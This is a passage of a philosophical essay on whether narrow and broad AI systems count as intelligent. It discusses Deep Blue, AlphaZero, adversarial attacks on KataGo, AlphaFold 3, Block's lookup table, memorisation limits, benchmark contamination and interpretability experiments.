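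Someone choosing between LOOK-UP and EQUATION wouldn't need the word "understands", as long as they asked about times that aren't in the table. If they had only the test scores, they could easily choose the wrong one, because LOOK-UP scored higher. A capability score under a stated protocol accurately records what happened in the test, but people usually need to know how a system will perform elsewhere.

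Nobody can list every way new conditions will differ from the test, so an evaluator has to generalise, either from success on many varied tasks or from knowledge of how the system works. Chen, Grimm and colleagues give this as one reason why researchers study systems' internal workings. We can therefore decide how far to trust a system without using the word "intelligent", but we still need to ask what produces its behaviour.

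Precise questions are less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether a system has a mind at all. Shevlin remarks that a person who asks whether her AI companion understands her may not be content with a technical report on its design. She may be asking whether it will give good advice, whether it remembers what she has told it, or whether it feels anything, and separating these questions would help her. But she may also want to know whether it thinks, and it would be too quick to tell her that this question has no answer. It has a clear answer for a kettle and for a person, and most people find the answer clear for Block's machine once they know how it works. The case for giving up the question is strongest for systems that fall in between, and we would need to know more about a language model to tell whether it is one of them.

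## Whether narrow systems count as intelligent

Some machines do one hard task better than any person, such as playing chess or Go or predicting the shapes of proteins. None of them can act outside its own domain, so they all fail on generality. If any of them is intelligent, it must be because of how it works or how robust its performance is. These machines are therefore useful cases for judging how far mechanism and robustness can establish intelligence without generality.

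### The calculator as a control

A pocket calculator adds by applying a procedure rather than looking up sums in a list. The procedure gives the right total even for numbers nobody has added before, in whichever order the user enters them. Although this method is general within arithmetic and almost always works unless a number is too long for the display, hardly anyone would say that the calculator thinks.

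People who judge intelligence by breadth can easily explain why a calculator isn't intelligent, since it can only do arithmetic. This is harder for people who judge by mechanism. Block's objection to stored replies doesn't apply to a machine that works out its answers, so he would have to exclude the calculator because its processing lacks "richness", a quality he could not define. Judging by robustness alone would rank the calculator among the most intelligent things ever made.

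### Deep Blue and "blind" search

In its 1997 match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Deep Blue chose its moves by searching through the moves it could make, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on. It scored the position at the end of each line, then worked backwards on the assumption that both sides would choose their best moves. Suppose Deep Blue can play a bold move or a quiet one, and the opponent has two possible replies to each. After the bold move, Deep Blue would end up either five points ahead or nine points behind. After the quiet move, it would be either one point ahead or level. The opponent would pick the reply that hurt Deep Blue most, so the bold move is worth −9 and the quiet move 0, and Deep Blue plays the quiet move.

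IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second on average, according to the philosopher Holger Lyre (2019), in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*. It scored them using rules that its engineers had drawn from grandmasters' knowledge. Murray Campbell, an IBM researcher, said there was "no psychology at work" in the machine. *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, a post to the academic mailing list Humanist, quotes him from an article that rated Deep Blue less intelligent than the stupidest person because it reacted without thinking. The post replies that one might as well deny that the Wright brothers achieved artificial flight because their aeroplane wasn't much like a bird.

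In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) agreed that Deep Blue was not really intelligent, but only because it was so narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. He rejected the popular argument that searching "blindly" through millions of moves ruled out intelligence. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to build it out of smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that no single neuron in a grandmaster's brain shows any intelligence either.

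When people told McDermott that grandmasters don't examine 200 million lines of play a second, he asked how they knew. He thought they were probably right, but their usual evidence was that grandmasters aren't aware of doing so, and we are unaware of most of what our brains do. If a grandmaster's skill came largely from comparing the board with 10,000 positions she had studied, we would call her insightful because the right position "just occurs to her". If a computer made the same comparisons, we would call it blind because we could see it check all 10,000.

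This argument shows that simple steps don't rule out intelligence, but it doesn't show that Deep Blue's steps produce it, since a calculator also works by simple steps. McDermott added that chess masters could read a log of Deep Blue's calculations, and that IBM refused to show Kasparov the logs during the match for this reason. They would have revealed Deep Blue's plans, just as a bug in Kasparov's hotel room would have revealed the strategy he discussed with his assistants. McDermott concluded that Deep Blue was "a little bit" intelligent.

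He went no further because breadth seemed to him to be the essence of intelligence. But a grandmaster absorbed in a game is thinking about chess, and it is hard to see why her ability to make coffee afterwards should make this thinking. A defender of breadth could answer that she plays using abilities that also serve her elsewhere, such as weighing risks and guessing what an opponent wants. That is a good answer, but it makes breadth important as evidence of how she plays, which is a point about mechanism.

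### When a solved task stops counting

Musser describes how the field redrew the boundary between machine and human after each advance, from chess and Go to chatbots, to keep the two apart. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, has noticed himself doing something similar. According to The Decoder, he said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but he now says that they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

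McDermott reported that Deep Blue's victory surprised many computer scientists. Only a year before the match, he had told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. Lyre seems to rewrite this history in saying that by the 1990s chess no longer inspired awe and almost all experts had seen the victory coming.

There are better and worse reasons to treat a task as weaker evidence of intelligence after a machine solves it. Deep Blue won at chess without most of the abilities that people use to play it, so winning became weaker evidence of those abilities. We can accept that without changing our idea of intelligence. Understanding how a program works is a worse reason to say it can't be thinking, because the same reasoning would imply that humans don't think if neuroscientists could fully explain the brain.

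### AlphaZero's learned judgement

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. This win surprised far more people than Deep Blue's, because computers had played Go only at amateur level a few years before. AlphaGo first learned from a database of millions of human moves, then improved by playing against itself. In the second game, its move 37 went against what Lyre calls a "millennium-old Go wisdom" and proved crucial.

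The following year AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone and beat AlphaGo by 100 games to none. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Lyre contrasts AlphaZero's self-learning with Deep Blue's fixed rules, and calls its abilities potentially generalisable. He still considers it far from AGI, because people have to give it a specific target. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the training method was more general than any of the networks it produced.

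AlphaZero also searches, but it judges positions with a neural network, which estimates the likely result of the game and assigns a probability to every possible next move. The search uses these estimates to concentrate on promising lines, so it examines far fewer positions than Deep Blue did. It usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. In training, AlphaZero plays itself repeatedly, and the training program adjusts the network to predict which moves the search will select and who will win.

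Someone who cares about mechanism may therefore credit AlphaZero with intelligence but not Deep Blue. Deep Blue's judgement of positions came from grandmasters, rather like the moves that Jones relayed between his two boards. AlphaZero learned its own, which fits Block's remark that a machine with general methods for learning would deserve credit for its answers. But Deep Blue did more than relay moves, since nobody had worked out most of them in advance. And Block thought that two identical machines would be equally intelligent whatever their histories, so having learned its judgement isn't enough to set AlphaZero apart. The judgement also has to work in a relevantly different way from Deep Blue's.

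### Chess ideas inside the network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked inside the chess network for ideas that human players use. They took positions from a large archive of human games and used ordinary software to label each one, for example by whether the player to move has both bishops or whether the opponent's queen could be captured. They then fitted a simple formula, called a probe, to predict the label from the network's internal activity, and tested it on positions they had held back. If the probe succeeds on these new positions, the network's activity contains the information in an easily readable form.

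Many of the probes succeeded, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. A probe partway through the network accounted for more than 75% of the variation in the overall scores that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, gave to positions. The network's activity also indicated whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network looked ahead to some extent before the search began. Early in training, AlphaZero's estimates depended mainly on which side had more pieces. King safety and the pieces' freedom to move became important only later. Other ideas, many of them about pawns, were hard or impossible to find in the network.

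McGrath and colleagues warned that their probes showed only correlation. Information can be present in a network without affecting its moves, and a probe may detect something that tends to accompany an idea rather than the idea itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested for an effect by altering the network's activity. They found the pattern of activity that corresponded to a strategic theme, strengthened it slightly, and gave the network puzzles on that theme. The network solved more of them, and it improved most when the pattern reliably indicated the theme. So at least some of these ideas affected how AlphaZero played.

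The researchers also looked for ideas that people didn't already have, by comparing the lines of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected, and extracting patterns that distinguished them. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped another AI system learn and it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. The published version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes how four leading grandmasters then tried to learn these ideas by solving puzzles, studying AlphaZero's solutions, and moving on to new puzzles based on the same ideas.

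The four grandmasters together matched AlphaZero's choice on 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its solutions and on 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one of them from none out of twelve to five. In one puzzle, the grandmaster had moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, to provoke a pawn into advancing, then brought it back to the same square. The pawn's advance exposed the enemy king just enough for a later queen sacrifice to work.

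Four grandmasters are too few to prove much, and Schut and colleagues point out that studying the solutions may only have encouraged them to look for stranger moves. Still, the grandmasters had to find moves in new positions, which they could not have done by memorising the solutions. If they did learn AlphaZero's ideas, those ideas were more general than a list of good moves.

These findings give AlphaZero a better claim to intelligence than its victories alone do, but they don't clearly separate it from Deep Blue. McGrath and colleagues took many of their chess ideas from Stockfish's hand-written scoring rules, so a conventional program contains those ideas more explicitly than AlphaZero does. But AlphaZero discovered them itself, along with others that nobody had written down.

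### The ring of stones

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. A beginner can learn to check whether a group is about to be captured. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, could fail to detect such a threat.

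KataGo learns by playing itself, much as AlphaZero does. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could get the output of KataGo's network for any position but could not see the network's weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win. At first it learned to trick KataGo into passing while behind on points, which ended the game too soon. The researchers blocked that trick and trained another adversary.

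The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour a move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet the adversary was so poor at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it.

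One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, normally a hopeless disadvantage. People later beat several other leading Go programs the same way. Wang and colleagues also report that another team trained an opponent that beat a replica of AlphaZero in 65% of games, so KataGo is not the only program of its kind with a weakness.

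KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

- Against a version of KataGo from May 2024, with much more training on ring positions, a new adversary won 56% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary beat a slightly older version 91% of the time, at a lower search setting, by tempting it to give away two stones for nothing.
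- They put KataGo through nine rounds in which it learned to resist an attack and the attacker then learned a new one. A fresh adversary still won 81% of games at a moderate search setting, after using less than 5% of the defender's computing power.
- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a quite different one, a vision transformer, and trained it to professional level. Ring attacks beat that too, which suggests that the cause may lie in learning by self-play.

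KataGo may understand something about Go, since it beats professionals in positions that neither side has seen before. A human champion would also show weaknesses if an opponent could play thousands of games against a copy of her that never learned. But a person who lost to the ring trick once could understand it after a few minutes' explanation and then recognise it at any size, anywhere on the board. KataGo trained on many examples and still lost to slightly different rings. It seems to have learned which groups are safe in common positions, but not the simple rule that determines whether a group is safe in every position.

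So KataGo only partly understands Go. Its judgement covers a great deal of the game, including much that human players miss, but it lacks something that a novice has. Ordinary matches could not reveal this gap, because strong opponents don't normally build the rings that expose it. Similarly, finding some general ideas inside AlphaZero's chess network doesn't show that it has all the ones a human player would consider basic.

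### Proteins with the binding site destroyed

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Researchers spent decades trying to predict the shape from the sequence. In 2020, in a blind test on unpublished structures, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes far more accurately than any earlier system. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that it did not derive them from a compact theory of how proteins fold. Lyre had already listed an earlier version of AlphaFold among the "remarkable steps" towards general AI.

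AlphaFold 3 and similar models also predict where a small molecule will attach to a protein, which matters for designing drugs. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether four of these models follow the physical forces that hold the two together. They started with a protein that binds ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. AlphaFold 3 placed the ATP almost perfectly. The researchers then changed all eleven amino acids that touch it. In one version they removed the parts that hold the ATP, in another they filled the pocket with bulky groups, and in a third they substituted amino acids with opposite properties.

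The models mostly kept putting the ATP in or near the same pocket, sometimes so that its atoms overlapped with the protein's, which is physically impossible. When the researchers made similar changes to 285 protein complexes, AlphaFold 3 left the molecule in place in more than half of the cases it had originally got right. The researchers also ran a detailed physical simulation to check what should happen to the ATP. It stayed bound 61% of the time in the natural protein and 42% of the time in the stripped pocket, but never in the other two versions. Leaving the ATP in the stripped pocket was therefore much less of a mistake than leaving it in a pocket full of bulky groups.

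Masters and colleagues suggest this happens because the models rely heavily on related sequences and known structures, and a search for these would probably return the same results after a few changes to the protein. The models did respond to some chemical changes. As the researchers added groups that should stop a sugar from binding, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the sugar out of its pocket, while another model, Chai-1, did so immediately.

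The models are still useful. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* cites earlier work in which AlphaFold 2's predicted structures were about as good as experimental ones for finding new molecules that bind. The models also do well on the kinds of protein that biologists usually study. But anyone who considered AlphaFold 3 intelligent because they thought it had worked out the physics of binding would have to reconsider.

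### Breadth, level and training on one task

All these programs outperform people at something, but that does not put them partway to AGI. Level of ability and generality are separate dimensions, as the calculator shows. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme rates the two separately, so a program can be superhuman at Go without counting as even a weak AGI. On this view, making AlphaZero even better at chess would not bring it any closer to general intelligence.

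Language models may look narrow too, since their basic training is a single task, predicting text. Blaise Agüera y Arcas considers this task special because it takes so much knowledge of the world. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains access to everything else. In Musser's article, he accepts that this is not true of human language, because people who lose language through brain damage may still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. But he sees no clear separation between language and reasoning in language models, and users can ask them to do an open-ended range of things. In 2023, he and Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

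He is right that a narrow training task need not produce a narrow system. AlphaZero also trains on a single goal, winning, but a network can win every game of chess without being able to do anything else. How general a system becomes depends on how much of the world it has to deal with to succeed at its task. This argument supports the claim that language models are general, but it doesn't settle whether they think or whether their abilities have gaps like KataGo's, where a small change that should not matter leads to failure.

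### Whether people are general

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, rejected the distinction between narrow and general intelligence on a podcast. "There is no such thing as general intelligence," he said, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. For example, he said, people are bad at chess compared with machines because we can't hold enough possible lines of play in memory.

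Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and today's large AI models come close to this. He was also more impressed than LeCun by human chess, since people invented the game and Magnus Carlsen plays it superbly with a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering. In January 2026, though, he told an audience at Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026).

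LeCun is right that nobody is good at everything, so narrowness is a matter of degree. But the differences are enormous. Deep Blue could not have learned draughts, let alone invented chess. Hassabis's appeal to unlimited time and memory is less convincing, because with enough of both, even a crude program that tried one rule after another could learn a vast range of things. His examples are more convincing, because they show what people have learned to do in one lifetime with a brain of limited size.

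The two men may also disagree less than they seem to. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, proposes giving up AGI as a goal in favour of specialised systems. But it also calls for an intelligence that can learn to beat humans at anything important that humans do. That still requires breadth in what a system can learn, though not in what it can already do.

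For the narrow systems themselves, the verdicts part as follows.

| System | Generality | Mechanism | Robustness | Where the verdicts part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Arithmetic only | A fixed general procedure | Almost complete within arithmetic | They hardly do: few people think it intelligent |
| Deep Blue | Chess only | Vast search, with scoring rules from grandmasters | Strong at chess, useless if the rules change | "A little bit" intelligent for McDermott; for Chollet, the credit belongs to its engineers |
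| AlphaGo and AlphaZero | One game per trained network, though the method can learn several | Search guided by learned judgement, including ideas new to grandmasters | Superhuman in normal play, but trained adversaries beat similar programs | Too narrow for those who judge by breadth; the strongest candidate here for those who judge by mechanism |
| AlphaFold 3 | Structures of biological molecules | Learned patterns, with heavy use of related proteins | Accurate on natural proteins, often wrong when the binding site changes | Impressive to those who judge by level of skill; doubtful for those who expect it to follow physics |

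## Whether broad ability could come from mere storage

Block's machine has broad ability without thought, but nobody could build it. If every lookup table small enough to exist would fail at what a broadly capable system can do, then broad ability is evidence that the system does more than look up stored answers. People could accept this evidence whether they think intelligence is the ability itself or the process behind it.

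### The size of the table

Block considers this objection himself. He cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences. That allows (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, different conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

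The machine could save space by storing the conversations as a branching tree, with one reply to each remark. The total would then fall to about 10^750, because only the interrogator's fifty sentences would multiply the possibilities. Even if the interrogator had only a million sentences to choose from at each turn, the machine would need 10^300 replies.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a language model can store. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model could predict them only by memorising them. Each string carried 704 bits of information. The researchers calculated how many fewer bits it took to write down all the strings with the model's help than without it, and counted that saving as what the model had memorised. As they added strings, the total rose and then levelled off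 at about 3.6 bits per parameter (another name for a weight). A model with 6.86 million parameters could hold about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings.

At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could store:

10^12 × 3.6 bits = 3.6 × 10^12 bits, or about 450 gigabytes

Identifying one of Block's 10^15 sensible sentences takes about 50 bits, so the model has room for at most 72 billion replies, even if it uses no space to record which remark each reply answers. The interrogator can open the conversation in 10^15 ways, so the model could store replies to only about one opening remark in 14,000, and would have no room left for replies to the second remark.

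The largest model in these measurements had only about 20 million parameters, so the figure for a trillion is an extrapolation. An error in it would make little difference, because a parameter that takes up 16 bits of memory can't hold more than 16 bits of information. Even at that limit, the model could answer only about one in 3,000 possible opening remarks. Real people open with "Hello, how are you?" far more often than with most of the alternatives, so a modest table could cover the likely remarks, but not all the possible ones.

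Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text, which the models memorised until they ran out of capacity. Given more text than they could hold, the models memorised less of each passage and became better at predicting text they had never seen. One theory is that a model that can't store every example separately has to save space by using what the examples have in common. Developers now train models far beyond this point. One recent model had 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion words and pieces of words, nearly 1,900 for each parameter, so it can have stored only a tiny fraction of that text word for word.

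### What an impossible machine can refute

Block needs only a logically possible machine to refute a definition, so the size of the table doesn't matter to him. If someone defined gold as whatever passes a jeweller's tests, an imaginary metal that passed them all without being gold would refute the definition, even if nobody could ever make it. But the possibility of such a metal would give the jeweller no reason to doubt a ring that had passed.

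Block's machine refutes the claim that being intelligent *is* having the capacity to reply sensibly. It doesn't refute the claim that every real thing with this capacity is intelligent, or prevent us from inferring intelligence from a good conversation.

Someone could fall back on the claim that a law of nature links the capacity with intelligence. Block replies that such a law would need an explanation, which might be that only a certain kind of cognitive structure can produce sensible replies. In that case we should identify intelligence with the structure. This seems right, but it is a large concession in practice, because anyone who observed the capacity could then infer the structure without looking inside.

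### How short a test can be

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber tried to make this inference precise in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He grants that Block's machine is conceivable and asks how long a conversation has to be to rule out any such machine that could physically exist.

His argument has two steps. In the first, he infers a general capacity from a sample of conversation. If three-quarters of the darts thrown at random at a board hit red, a large part of the board is probably red. Similarly, if a machine can respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible series of remarks, its chance of succeeding on three-quarters of a random sample is less than about 1 in 500 for a hundred series, and about 1 in 10^27 for a thousand.

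The second step goes from the capacity to the size of the table. Each extra bit of text from the interrogator doubles the number of possible conversations, so even an enormous increase in storage lets a table last only slightly longer. Shieber estimates that the whole universe could store fewer than 10^200 bits. Since 2^670 is larger than that, and written English carries roughly one bit per character, a test of 670 characters is long enough to exceed that limit. That is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. If he had underestimated the universe's storage by a thousand orders of magnitude, the test would need about 800 words.

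Block speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case his machine's tapes could fit inside a head. Shieber answers that a region's surface area sets a physical limit on how much information it can hold, however finely the matter inside can be divided.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, also allowed for the time signals take to cross the store, which cut the longest test a table could pass to about 27 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre could keep up a test for less than six seconds. By the same reasoning, a trillion-parameter model would last about 42 characters, or eight words, so it would run out during the first remark, as the calculation from Block's figures also showed.

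Shieber is right about what a short test can exclude, but these results depend on testers choosing their remarks unpredictably. Most interrogators in Jones and Bergen's Turing test made small talk, and a machine with stored replies to common small talk could last much longer than Shieber's limit.

### What a small program has to do instead

A language model, unlike a table, uses the same weights for every remark. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) reports an argument that several of Searle's critics have based on this difference. They say that a giant table wouldn't understand its replies, but that such a table couldn't exist. To explain how a compact and efficient program could hold the same conversation, they argue, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason.

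Aaronson finds this extremely interesting but declines to endorse it, because it seems to imply that a program could have a mind *because* it was compact. Treating compactness as evidence rather than a cause can answer that worry. If a student brings one page of notes into an exam and answers every question, the small page doesn't make her clever, but it shows that she didn't copy all the answers from it.

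Aaronson argues against the claim that no computer could ever pass Turing's test. Since a finite table would pass any test of limited length, he says, people who make this claim must argue instead that any program that passed would be impossibly large, or impossibly hard to write. He sees no prospect of anyone proving that. The size of the table also doesn't prove that a small program could pass, and the evidence for that has to come from building one.

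Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turns the contrast between storage and compact methods into a measure. The measure is the logarithm of the number of independent answers a system can give, divided by the length of the system's full description. A table of the products of single digits takes about 700 bits, and a table for numbers up to a hundred takes about 70,000. The multiplication method children learn at school takes about 800 bits, including the single-digit table, and works for numbers of any length. Choi says a system "memorizes" if its description must grow with the number of answers it can give, and "knows" if its description stays the same size however many answers it can give.

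Choi recommends testing a system on cases too numerous to store. For example, there are about 8 × 10^19 pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a trillion-parameter model could not store even one bit for each pair. If it could reliably multiply such numbers without a calculator, it would have to be working out the answers.

Choi's measure is a good way to tell calculation from storage, but it doesn't show whether a system that calculates also thinks. By his definition, the school method for addition "knows" addition, though hardly anyone would say it thinks. He also leaves correctness out of the measure, so a system that gave endless wrong answers could score well. His firmest conclusion depends on there being infinitely many sums, whereas Block's interrogator has only an hour. Block points out that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a Turing test that lasted five hundred years.

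### What the table would have to contain

Drew McDermott, who had found Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent, later estimated how many possible conversations Block's machine would have to cover, in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). He lets the interrogator type up to 500 characters per turn. Even if most of the words come from a list of 10,000 common ones, he estimates that there are about 3.3 × 10^367 possible inputs at each turn. Over fifty turns, that makes more than 10^18,000 paths through the conversation.

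The table has to store a time for every character as well as the words. If the interrogator asks Aunt Bertha for 347 + 702 and then for 40,803 divided by 203, she should take longer over the second. Replies typed at a steady pace would show the interrogator that they came from a machine.

Memory is an even greater problem. Suppose the interrogator says, "My name is Pradeep", and asks for the name half an hour later. The table needs one enormous set of continuations for Pradeep and others for Fred and Michio, all identical except for the name. Any programmer would rather store the name once and insert it when needed. But a machine that does this is no longer a plain table, because it keeps track of a fact and uses it in new places. McDermott thinks that anyone who tried to shrink the table enough to build it would have to solve the ordinary problems of AI research, such as how to represent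 knowledge and follow a change of topic.

McDermott also denies that the full table would obviously be unintelligent. Programmers often speed up a program by computing its results in advance and storing them. If scientists had a computer model of a human mind, an automatic procedure could in principle turn it into Block's table in the same way. McDermott argues that we should then attribute to the table whatever mental states we would have attributed to the model. This is hard to accept. The table would give the same answers as the model, but a calculator that looks up sums in a list isn't adding, even if an adding machine produced the list. Likewise, any thinking seems to have happened while the procedure was filling the table.

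In 2005 the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami objected to Block, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows it to be unintelligent and that its internal processes are irrelevant. To support this, one could keep talking after the hour is up, when the machine will have no replies left. Block would reply that programmers could have made the table long enough to outlast any person. But the objection succeeds against real tables, since Shieber's calculation shows that their behaviour would almost immediately reveal that they are unintelligent.

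### Small machines that might not think

All these answers rule out the table. They don't rule out every compact process that someone might call unintelligent, and Block described several.

One of Block's examples is a computer that imitates a philosopher by computing the path of every particle in the philosopher's body. A human body contains roughly 10^28 atoms, which is tiny compared with 10^750. The simulation also needs no more storage for a longer conversation, because it solves the same equations again for each moment. Block says that if the equipment could run the simulation for an hour, it might be able to run it for a decade. Another version would simulate only the philosopher's neurons.

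Block doubts that the first machine thinks because it only computes the paths of particles so as to mimic someone doing philosophy. But he can't defend this doubt as he defended his verdict on the table, by pointing to how little processing takes place. Shieber finds the claim hard to distinguish from Searle's view that no program could be enough for thought, and reports that Block told him in 2002 that the claim goes too far. The arithmetic therefore rules out the table, the case on which most people agree, but not the cases about which even Block has had doubts.

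Block's other suggestion is to combine a small table with tricks. Real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine could imitate them whenever it had no suitable reply. It could also keep to Basic English, which has only 850 words. McDermott describes similar tricks by entrants for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on Turing's test. They invented zany characters, got the judges to talk about themselves, and filled the five-minute conversations with long prepared speeches. He considers the programs "ridiculously easy to expose".

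Such tricks may help a machine pass for a tired or eccentric person, but they would not help it find the fault in a program or prove a theorem. They are therefore less likely to fool someone who judges by broad ability rather than imitation.

A large collection of partial rules is a more serious possibility. Each rule might work for one family of cases, and together they might cover many tasks but fail unexpectedly on cases that none of them handles, as KataGo did with rings of stones. Arguments about storage can't exclude this, because a rule that covers a million cases may need no more storage than one that covers ten.

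### When the answers leak

A model can easily store the answers to a test, even though it can't store a reply to everything. The answers to a thousand multiple-choice questions with four options each take up 2,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, fewer than 600 parameters could hold them, though the model would need more to recognise the questions. If the training text includes a test and its answers, which researchers call contamination, a high score may show only that the model has memorised them.

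Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models reproduce parts of their training text word for word. This happens more often when the model is larger, the passage appeared more times in training, or the prompt includes more of the preceding text. A well-known test question that hundreds of websites have copied is therefore much more likely to be memorised than a typical sentence.

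The most direct way to check whether a model saw the test questions in training is to search the training text for them. This can miss paraphrases and translations, and outsiders usually don't have the text. They can instead give the model the first half of a question and see whether it completes the rest exactly. But a model may complete a passage correctly without having seen it, just as it may answer a sum that was not in its training text. Morris and colleagues found that when they trained models on enough text, with duplicates removed, the models completed unseen passages almost as often as passages from training. A tester therefore has to compare how often the model completes the suspect questions with how often it completes similar ones that it can't have seen.

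Another check measures how well the model predicts a passage, on the assumption that it predicts text from its training data better than new text. Morris and colleagues tested this on models with about 1.5 billion parameters. On a scale where guessing scores 50%, the check scored 96% for a model trained on 19 million short passages, but only 55% for one trained on 171 million. They predict that it would do no better than guessing on an average passage for today's models, which train on far more text per parameter. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a passage was absent from the training data, though the check might still detect a question that appeared there many times.

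A test is safer if its questions have been kept secret or their answers did not exist when the model was trained. Shieber argues similarly that a transcript of a conversation can impress an outsider even if the questioner and the programmer agreed on the questions beforehand, so the only way to be sure is to ask one's own. New questions rule out remembered answers, but the model may still have been trained on very similar questions, which is the problem ARC Prize had with its secret puzzles.

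## What examination of the insides of AI systems has shown

A broadly capable language model can't store an answer to every question it can handle, so it must do more than look up answers. It might follow general procedures, or a vast collection of partial rules. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by examining the numbers a network computes as it runs.

### Altering the inside

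When a network reads a piece of text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for a pattern in these numbers that tracks, for example, whether the text mentions a particular bridge. They then alter the pattern, let the network finish its calculation, and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a well-known experiment by researchers at Anthropic. They found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, and that reached full strength only for that bridge. When they held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge," instead of its normal answer that it has no physical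 form.

Probes alone give much weaker evidence than probes combined with changes to a model's activations, because a probe can detect information that has no effect on what the model does. The evidence for the chess ideas that McGrath and colleagues found in AlphaZero has this weakness, since they used only probes. It is also not always clear what a probe has found. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) cites a study by Sahoo and colleagues, whose probes could tell from a model's activations which type of reasoning a task involved. The probes were accurate because different types of task came in different formats, not because the model was computing differently.

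Altering one pattern shows that it matters, but not what the whole procedure is. Suppose researchers think that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two, then adding the third to the subtotal. They run it on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then copy the activations thought to hold the second sum's subtotal, 9, into the first sum. If they are right, the network should now answer 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. If such swaps work at every step of the proposed procedure and for many inputs, the procedure is a "causal abstraction" of the network. It leaves out most of the detail, but each of its steps corresponds to a part of the network that has the effects it should have. This connects the procedure, which is Marr's middle level, to the physical calculation that carries it out.

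### A network that adds on a clock

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the most complete account of a learned procedure. The researchers trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Their clock had 113 hours, so 55 + 71 came to 13. At first a network memorised its training examples and did badly on other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on those other sums rose to nearly 100%.

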